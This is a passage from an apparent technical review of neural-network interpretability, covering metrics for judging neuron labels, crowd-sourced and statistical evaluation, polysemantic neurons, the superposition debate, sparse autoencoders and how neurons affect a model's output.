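Precision doesn't fall when the label is too broad, and recall doesn't fall when it is too narrow. (These names treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron, so they swap the two names.) Accuracy falls in both cases, but by less when the concept is rarer. If only 100 pictures showed feathers, deleting half the occurrences would lower accuracy by 0.0005.

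To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of neurons, both in simulations and on real neurons from vision and language models. Five of the 18 metrics passed: intersection over union, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every possible firing level. CLIP-Dissect's metric passed with some settings but not others.

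The simulation score is a correlation, but its usual form fails. When the researchers drew test inputs at random, adding false occurrences lowered the correlation for 99.9 percent of real neurons. When half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, as in the usual procedure, the correlation fell for only 60 percent. Random inputs rarely include a case where the concept is present and the neuron is silent, so a test dominated by strong activations measures little besides precision.

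Passing is a minimum requirement, so the team also tried the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as output neurons trained to recognise a category. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 being a perfect score. Correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, F1 and intersection over union both scored 0.81, and correlation on the mixture of strong and random inputs scored 0.66. Hidden neurons may be harder to test, since there may be no single word that describes what they respond to.

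A label can pass a test on generated pictures and still be too narrow. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn each candidate label into a prompt for an image generator and measure how often the pictures activate the neuron. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" passed with a rate of 0.98, while "small round beards", a label drawn from the pictures that activated the same neuron most strongly, reached only 0.26. On average, their labels activated the neurons 86 percent of the time, against 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect. But the method also uses this rate to remove bad labels, so a high average is partly to be expected. The rate is also a form of recall, so "curly dense coat" would score just as well if the neuron responded to every kind of fur.

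### Asking people about the whole range

To calculate a correlation, someone must judge whether the concept is present in every input, not only in those that activate the neuron most strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calculated that paying three people to check a standard collection of 50,000 pictures would cost about $600 for a single label. A small random sample would cost less, but it could miss a rare concept entirely. If one picture in a hundred contains the concept, a sample of 90 has a 40 percent chance of containing no examples.

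The study used importance sampling instead. It favoured pictures that were expected to contribute most to the correlation, typically those where the neuron responded strongly and SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, rated the concept as likely. It then weighted the pictures to correct for this bias, so a picture ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw counted a tenth as much. Every picture had some chance of being picked, so weak activations still entered the estimate. In trials, this method needed about a thirtieth as many pictures as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

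Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", 13 percent of the answers were wrong, which matters a great deal when the concept is rare. If 1 percent of pictures contain a lizard and a rater answers "yes", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lizard is really there:

(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) = 0.06

A second "yes" raises the probability to 0.31, but if the starting probability is 50 percent, two "yes" answers give 0.98. The researchers therefore ran the calculation with SigLIP's estimate for each picture as the starting point, which cut the number of ratings they needed to about a fifth. They also ran it with a flat 1 percent for every picture. Both versions assume that raters err independently and equally often on all pictures, so neither corrects for a picture that misleads everybody.

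The team tested 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $720, using two raters and 90 pictures per label. The labels came from five methods and covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks. Even the best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only 0.19. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.16. The other three scored about 0.12, including two that use language models to write detailed descriptions. The researchers suggest that Linear Explanations scored highest because it is the only method designed to match the whole range of activations.

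Two of the study's authors had developed both leading methods, and the winner, Linear Explanations, got its labels from SigLIP, which also helped to choose the pictures. Linear Explanations still came first with the flat starting probability, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on SigLIP's estimates. Part of the low correlation comes from restricting each label to one concept. In an automated test on one of the networks, allowing combinations of about two concepts raised the correlation for Linear Explanations from 0.30 to 0.35. The raters were not experts, which may have favoured simple labels over technical ones.

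### Error margins

Some researchers estimate how far a particular label can be trusted, rather than ranking labels. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) did this for labels from concept induction in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They collected pictures from Google Images and measured how often each neuron responded to things outside its label. About 84 percent of buffet pictures activated the "buffet" neuron at least slightly. Of the pictures without a buffet, 12.4 percent activated it above 20 percent of its maximum, and 0.8 percent activated it above 60 percent. The last two figures are the label's error margins at those activation levels.

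The 12.4 percent does not limit how often the reading "buffet" is wrong when the neuron fires at that level, although Dalal and colleagues interpret it that way. That frequency also depends on how common the concept is. In the feathers example, the neuron fires on 1,200 of the 99,000 pictures without feathers, a margin of 1.2 percent, yet 60 percent of its firings are wrong. If one picture in a hundred showed a buffet, a neuron with a margin of 12.4 percent would be wrong in about 92 percent of its firings, even if it never missed a buffet.

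The margins are still useful for comparing neurons and activation levels, and they show the benefit of reading several neurons together. One "skyscraper" neuron exceeded 20 percent of its maximum activation on 21.9 percent of pictures without a skyscraper, while all four neurons associated with skyscrapers did so together on 0.9 percent. But requiring all four to activate lowers recall, since 99 percent of skyscraper pictures activated the single neuron to some degree and 81 percent activated all four.

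An error margin is also reliable only if future pictures resemble the ones used to measure it. To check this, the researchers took 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, and paid people to fill in missing annotations. Of 132 margins (33 concepts or groups of concepts at four activation levels), 72 were significantly lower on the new pictures, which the researchers counted as confirmation. The "buffet" margin rose from 12.4 to 25.8 percent. A further test on the confirmed margins alone adds little, because the researchers had already selected them for being lower.

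### Statistical guarantees

The measured score of a label depends partly on which pictures happened to be in the test. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrowed a tool from learning theory to limit this effect. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, and labelling searches for a concept that matches a neuron, so similar mathematics applies to both. For accuracy, suppose there are M candidate labels and n test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured accuracy is then within r of its true value, where:

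r = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

The label with the highest measured score is therefore at most 2r worse than the best candidate. The theorem requires that the list of candidates be finite and that the test inputs be drawn independently from the population of interest. Even the best candidate may be a poor label.

With 1,000 candidates, 100,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. Even this tight bound is too wide to separate "feathers" from "unicorn", whose accuracies differed by only 0.6 points. For intersection over union, n includes only the pictures where the neuron fires or the concept is present. The feathers example has 2,200 of these, so r rises to about 0.05. The true value for "feathers" then lies between roughly 0.31 and 0.41, while "unicorn" scores 0. The looser bound is far more useful because intersection over union is a better metric than accuracy. Estimates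 of accuracy also settled fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations, while estimates of recall were especially poor for rare concepts because few inputs contained them.

The paper's other method gives each neuron a set of labels instead of just one. It creates 100 new datasets by picking inputs from the original at random with replacement, and runs the labelling method on each. It then collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the runs. If 70 runs gave "bird", 20 gave "feather" and 6 gave "wing", the set would contain all three. A neuron with one label in its set has a more stable meaning, at least on this dataset, than a neuron with six. On an image network, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose suggestions included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

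Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. This guarantee assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other by a fixed margin, so it does not cover a neuron with two equally good labels. The exact bound is in doubt because the formula in the theorem differs from the one derived in its proof. The proof also treats the resampled datasets as fresh, independent samples, although they all come from the same pictures.

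### Labels that change with the dataset

Resampling adds nothing new to a dataset, so a label can hold up in every run and still fail on other data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an older language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Their "neurons" are positions in this final list, not MLP neurons. Among questions from Quora, the ones with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top examples described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

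To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences from four datasets. Some groups held the sentences with the highest values for one of 25 neurons, some held those with the highest values for a random mixture of all 768 numbers, and some held random sentences. The annotators did not know which groups were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron groups, 82 percent of the mixture groups and 14 percent of the random groups. The patterns were therefore real features of the sentences, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

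Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Neighbouring sentences tend to be alike, so any group from the edge of the space will seem to have a theme. And some annotators find patterns much more readily than others. But some meanings did carry over between datasets. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs. For 1.9 percent of pairs, this held in all four datasets.

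The random mixtures succeeded, but Network Dissection found that mixing AlexNet's neurons destroyed most of the matches. The two studies used different networks and tests. An annotator who can name any pattern will find one more easily than a program that has to match a fixed list of concepts.

Later work suggests that the dataset is one of several choices that can affect a result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large learned set. The text used, how examples were sampled, which model wrote the descriptions and how its instructions were worded together explained more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. Scores from papers that use different procedures may therefore not be comparable.

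### When well-scored descriptions fail

The best-known test of sentence labels used the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, only 0.6 percent of the total, while Feldhus and Kopf's survey gives a figure of 1,000.

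Their observational test checked whether a neuron fires on text that fits its label, and only on such text. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, put each into a sentence and recorded whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. On average, 64 percent of the fitting phrases activated the neuron, and 50 percent of the activating passages fitted. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not to "Thursday". Any activation above zero counted as firing, so some of the failures involve weak responses that a description based on the strongest excerpts was unlikely to cover.

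A description can score above 0.8 and still do this badly because the simulation score used only ten excerpts, five of the neuron's strongest and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts will reveal the mistake is about 0.5 percent. The extra labels test later exposed the same weakness.

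The wording of the descriptions also caused problems. More than 30 percent contained the phrase "related to", and others had the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The second wording leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron, so the neuron's response to one wouldn't clearly count for or against the label.

The researchers then ran a causal test of whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. In one example, while the model completes "The year after 2023 is", they replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such swaps on groups of neurons, using tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons selected by their descriptions affected the answers about as much as randomly selected ones, except for numbers.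 Neurons selected because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the 20 percent that tracked the words best accounted for 80 percent of the total effect.

The failure was therefore at least partly due to the descriptions, since relevant neurons existed and could be found with a simple correlation. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron had an effect, and they concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best unit to study. Arora and colleagues have since changed a model's answers through small sets of neurons, which makes that conclusion less certain. Causal tests of descriptions are still uncommon. Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that rely on the simulation score or a close variant, and three that intervene on the model.

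Descriptions have improved since 2023, but Chen (2026) raises doubts about what their scores mean. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen looked for rules that could score well without access to the descriptions. OpenAI's test files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. A rule that predicts high activation throughout those five and none elsewhere requires no understanding of the neuron, yet its correlation averaged 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the excerpts, so the order did not inflate its score.

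In another popular test, called fuzzing, a language model reads excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. For features of a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 small, the software had usually marked more tokens in the decoys than in the genuine examples. Given the number of marks in the decoys, a rule that only counted marks was right 96.9 percent of the time, averaged over genuine examples and decoys, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models. When Chen removed the difference in the number of marks, one of the language models performed almost the same, so it had evidently not been using that difference.

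The descriptions contain some information. With a commercial model called Jev making the predictions, the GPT-2 XL descriptions scored 0.197 when paired with the right neurons and 0.017 when shuffled. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features or methods are wrong. But the level of a score means little on its own, so Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best result that a rule can achieve on the same items without the description.

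## Neurons that respond to several things

A description of a neuron can score badly because the description is poor or because the neuron doesn't stand for any one thing. A well-known example of the second case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

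### Broad, either-or and polysemantic

A neuron isn't polysemantic just because it responds to many different inputs.

| Case | Example | What a high activation indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Any dog, from terrier to husky | There is a dog |
| Either-or concept | A red light or a pedestrian | The car must stop |
| Polysemantic neuron | A cat's face or a car's front | One of two things with nothing obvious in common |
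| Distributed code | A pattern over several neurons that stands for a red ball | Only part of the answer |

The InceptionV1 neuron can be labeled "cat face OR car front", so the wording of a label doesn't show whether a neuron represents an either-or concept or is polysemantic. A more useful test is whether the rest of the network has to treat the inputs differently. A driving network should brake for both red lights and pedestrians, so it can use one neuron for both when braking. An image classifier has to give different answers for cats and cars, so it needs other neurons, such as one for wheels, to tell them apart.

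Distributed codes come in two forms, composition and superposition, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal. In composition, each neuron has its own meaning, so a red ball might activate one neuron for "red" and another for "round". In superposition, the patterns for different things overlap, and a single neuron may mean nothing on its own.

A polysemantic neuron's activation is especially hard to turn into a probability. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron fires on 600 cats and 400 cars in one collection of pictures. Someone who reads each firing as "cat" will be right 60 percent of the time. In a collection of street photographs, the same neuron might fire on 20 cats and 980 cars, and the same reading would be right 2 percent of the time.

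### The argument for superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, while superposition is one possible explanation of it, a distinction drawn in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed the explanation in detail. Their reasoning depends on five premises:

1. A network can reduce its error by representing more features than it has neurons.
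2. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across a layer, and a stronger feature produces the same pattern at a larger scale.
3. Most features are absent from most inputs, so two given features are rarely active together.
4. Directions that are almost at right angles interfere with each other only slightly, and the network can filter out much of the interference.
5. Training finds an arrangement that takes advantage of this.

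If all five hold, a layer will have more feature directions than neurons. Some neurons must then help represent several features, which may have nothing in common except that they seldom occur together.

The second premise is less secure than it once seemed. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If the direction alone determined the feature, changing the strength should only have made one effect weaker or stronger.

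### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested the other premises in networks small enough to understand completely. One of them receives five numbers, each giving the strength of a feature, and has to reduce them to two and then recover all five:

hidden numbers: h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W holds one direction for each of five features, and the network uses the same directions to recover the features. When all the features are usually active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When the features are equally important and each is active in only 5 percent of inputs, the network can represent all five by arranging their directions in a regular pentagon.

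Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the network calculates:

| Feature | Before ReLU | After ReLU | After ReLU, with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
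| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative interference without changing the correct reading. A negative bias removes the rest but makes the correct reading too low. Lengthening all the directions to about 1.2 and lowering the bias to −0.45 would bring the reading for feature 1 back to 1, but a feature at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks have a slight negative bias as a compromise.

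The arrangement fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a strength of 1, then without a bias each gets a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, gets 0.62. But if features are independent and each is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active in only about 2 percent of inputs. Without ReLU, the extra features would never be worth the interference, however rare they were.

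This shows that superposition can occur, but not how common it is. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Training did not reliably produce the pentagon, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. The network applies ReLU only to its five outputs, so the two hidden numbers are not neurons in the usual sense. Rotating the pentagon would change which features each hidden number responds to without changing any output.

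*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test of whether a small layer can stand in for a larger one. The larger layer had 8,192 neurons, only a few of them active at a time, and its features came from training on real text. A layer of 1,024 neurons learned to imitate it with a normalised error of 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy. But the smaller layer was trained only to copy, so the result doesn't show that language models develop such an arrangement when they learn to predict text.

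### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not by itself show that superposition is occurring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point and notes that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each predict a different next token, and only one feature is present at a time. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

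- If the neuron fires only for A, the network always gets A right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. The loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the layer has one neuron and represents only one distinction. Bricken and colleagues saw the same effect in language models they trained. They allowed only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

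### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The standard method is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activations as input, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations, most of which are zero, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

rebuilt activations = bias + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

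Each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f values.

The pentagon shows why the penalty matters. When feature 1 is active at strength 1, an autoencoder that has learned all five directions could rebuild the hidden numbers using d₁ alone, with f₁ = 1, or using the two neighbouring directions, each at strength 1.62. The squared difference is zero either way, but the f values add up to 1 in the correct solution and 3.24 in the other, so the penalty favours the correct one.

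Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method in 2023 to a one-block transformer with a layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. In their ratings on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't suggest any meaning for it, while the median feature scored 12.

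One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25 percent when the feature was barely active to 98 percent when its activation was above 5. No single neuron matched the feature. At least 27 neurons contributed substantially to its direction, and the neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

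To check that the network used this direction, the researchers removed the feature's contribution, and the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. A second network, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar feature, with activations that had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. However, the researchers chose this example because script is easy to recognise automatically, and a concept such as "text about fantasy games" is much harder to check.

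### What the features gain and lose

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since applied sparse autoencoders to far larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The features are often easier to describe than neurons, but the activations rebuilt from them leave out information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have improved since then.

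Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder with exactly the right number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

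Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part was set at random and training could not freely change it. One version had fixed random directions, another could adjust its random directions only slightly, and a third had a random rule for when each feature became active.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random versions |
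|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with adjustable directions is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a direction within this limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature unrelated to the starting point, which is a large overlap in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. Even so, the gaps in the table are small, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that training found real features.

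A related test randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. When the researchers kept a trained model's weights but replaced each word's input with fresh random noise, scores fell to about chance.

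A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because text already has a simple structure. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to label, and even an untrained network passes on information about which word it received. Heap and colleagues found that in every layer of random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as features for abstract concepts should, but interpretability scores don't measure this difference.

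Autoencoders also have less of an advantage over neurons than researchers once assumed. Arora and colleagues found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few MLP neurons as autoencoder features.

### The case against superposition

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most influential examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce those examples. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there until later neurons used it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example with the right structure.

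The main new evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data but added newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original design made the later layers overflow, and that poor interpretability tools made them seem even harder to interpret.

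Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest networks stood for broader concepts. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car in a small network, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the superposition account for this family of image networks, because if a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest networks should have combined the most unrelated features. However, a language model may need to represent many more features for its size.

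Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new, related meanings during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. This explanation is open to doubt because people can find a link between almost any two things after the fact. Observing the neuron during training makes the link more convincing, because the neuron should respond to the intermediate step, "diy", before it responds to "do it yourself".

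In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all changed between the two studies, so the figures don't show how much more interpretable neurons themselves have become.

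The essay calls its thesis a working hypothesis, and a footnote explains that the 90 percent depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. A strict count would treat these as extra meanings, though they could also be considered offshoots of the main one. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron seem to have more meanings than it does. Some of that neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

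### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between these two views, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream (a transformer's running representation of each token) but not in the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

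Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Superposition in both places would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- VPD, a method for breaking a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Layer sizes illustrate the second reason. In a model with 12 blocks like those of the original transformer, 24,576 neurons would have to pass information through a residual stream of only 512 numbers. The fourth reason depends on VPD having found all the components, because any it missed would raise the count.

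Some evidence for superposition among neurons is also weaker than it first seemed. One toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's apparent advantage to an unintended mixing of its inputs, and the advantage disappears without that mixing.

Linsefors also has to explain how models can store more facts than they have neurons. Part of the answer is that a layer's capacity depends on its weights, which far outnumber its neurons. A layer with 2,048 neurons, 512 inputs and 512 outputs has about two million weights. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how to build an MLP layer that stores F facts using a number of weights proportional to F × log F, the best possible rate. But a Hebbian memory adds many associations together in the same weights, so a model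 that stored facts this way would not need a neuron for each fact.

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, superposition in the residual stream would make the connections between neurons hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard individual neurons as polysemantic, but they argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features would have to communicate through the residual stream. In the pentagon, a neuron that writes feature 1 would seem to have a connection of 0.31 to any neuron that reads feature 2, even if the two features never appeared together. Someone reading the weights could mistake this interference for a rule the network had learned.

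### Clean neurons in large numbers

The most direct reply to Cammarata is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. For each model, the study kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and found how many it had to keep to limit the rise in prediction loss to 2.9 percent.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
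|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, the share fell as the models got larger, but the number of neurons rose. This doesn't contradict the 90 percent estimate, because 286,000 neurons could each have one clear meaning. But anyone trying to explain a prediction by reading all the neurons behind it would have far too many to read. The same group plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

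Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some support for Cammarata in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't measure the share of neurons with one job, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

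### What counts as one meaning

These counts all depend on which responses are grouped together as one concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, acknowledges that this choice can determine whether a neuron is polysemantic, but also accepts that some neurons really are.

A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may have a single meaning, "the word *bank*", if it recognises the word before the model has worked out which sense applies. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) reports that most of the neurons that responded to both senses of a word were of this kind, so standard measures would overestimate superposition by counting them. These neurons were less useful than others for telling the two senses apart.

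The cat-and-car neuron is harder to classify. If it responded to some visual pattern that cats' faces and cars' fronts share, such as two round shapes set symmetrically above a horizontal line, it would have a single meaning that people had missed. Researchers could test this with drawings that contain the pattern but show neither a cat nor a car. If the neuron did not respond to the drawings, "cat face OR car front" would remain the more accurate label. Even if one response had developed from the other during training, an inspector could not tell from the neuron's activation which of the two was in the picture.

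Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a question about password-cracking software and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, so a label based on inputs would make the neuron look polysemantic. But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of "John the Ripper", the name of the password-cracking program. The automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John".

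## What a neuron does to the network's output

Someone labelling the "John" neuron can describe either the texts that make it fire or the word it makes more likely. A description of the texts has to cover both password crackers and Gospels, while the word is a single name. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) calls these approaches input-centred and output-centred. Nearly all the labelling methods described so far are input-centred, because they start from pictures or texts that activate a neuron. The output side is in some ways simpler, because the activation of an MLP neuron in a transformer is used in only one way.

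### One vector, two directions

When a neuron fires, it adds a list of numbers to the residual stream. This list is the neuron's output vector, which is one row of the matrix W₂. Training sets the vector, and afterwards it is the same for every input. Only the activation varies:

contribution = activation × output vector

At the end, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The more closely the two align, the higher that token's score, or logit. If a neuron's output vector points the same way as the vector for "again", a positive activation makes "again" more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

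A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, but many current language models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which can. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and calculates two weighted sums, here called the gate g and the input u:

activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Swish is a smooth version of ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative, so the gate controls how much of u gets through. In between, it dips slightly below 0, which gives four possible combinations of signs:

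| Gate g | Input u | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 × 3 = 5.28 | strong push along the output vector |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 × −3 = −5.28 | strong push against it |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 × 3 = −0.72 | weak push against it |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 × −3 = 0.72 | weak push along it |

The "John" neuron works as in the second row. Shone and Dunlap found that its activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it adds its output vector in reverse, and this reversed vector promotes "John". Interpreting a strongly negative activation as "not John" would therefore get the neuron's role backwards.

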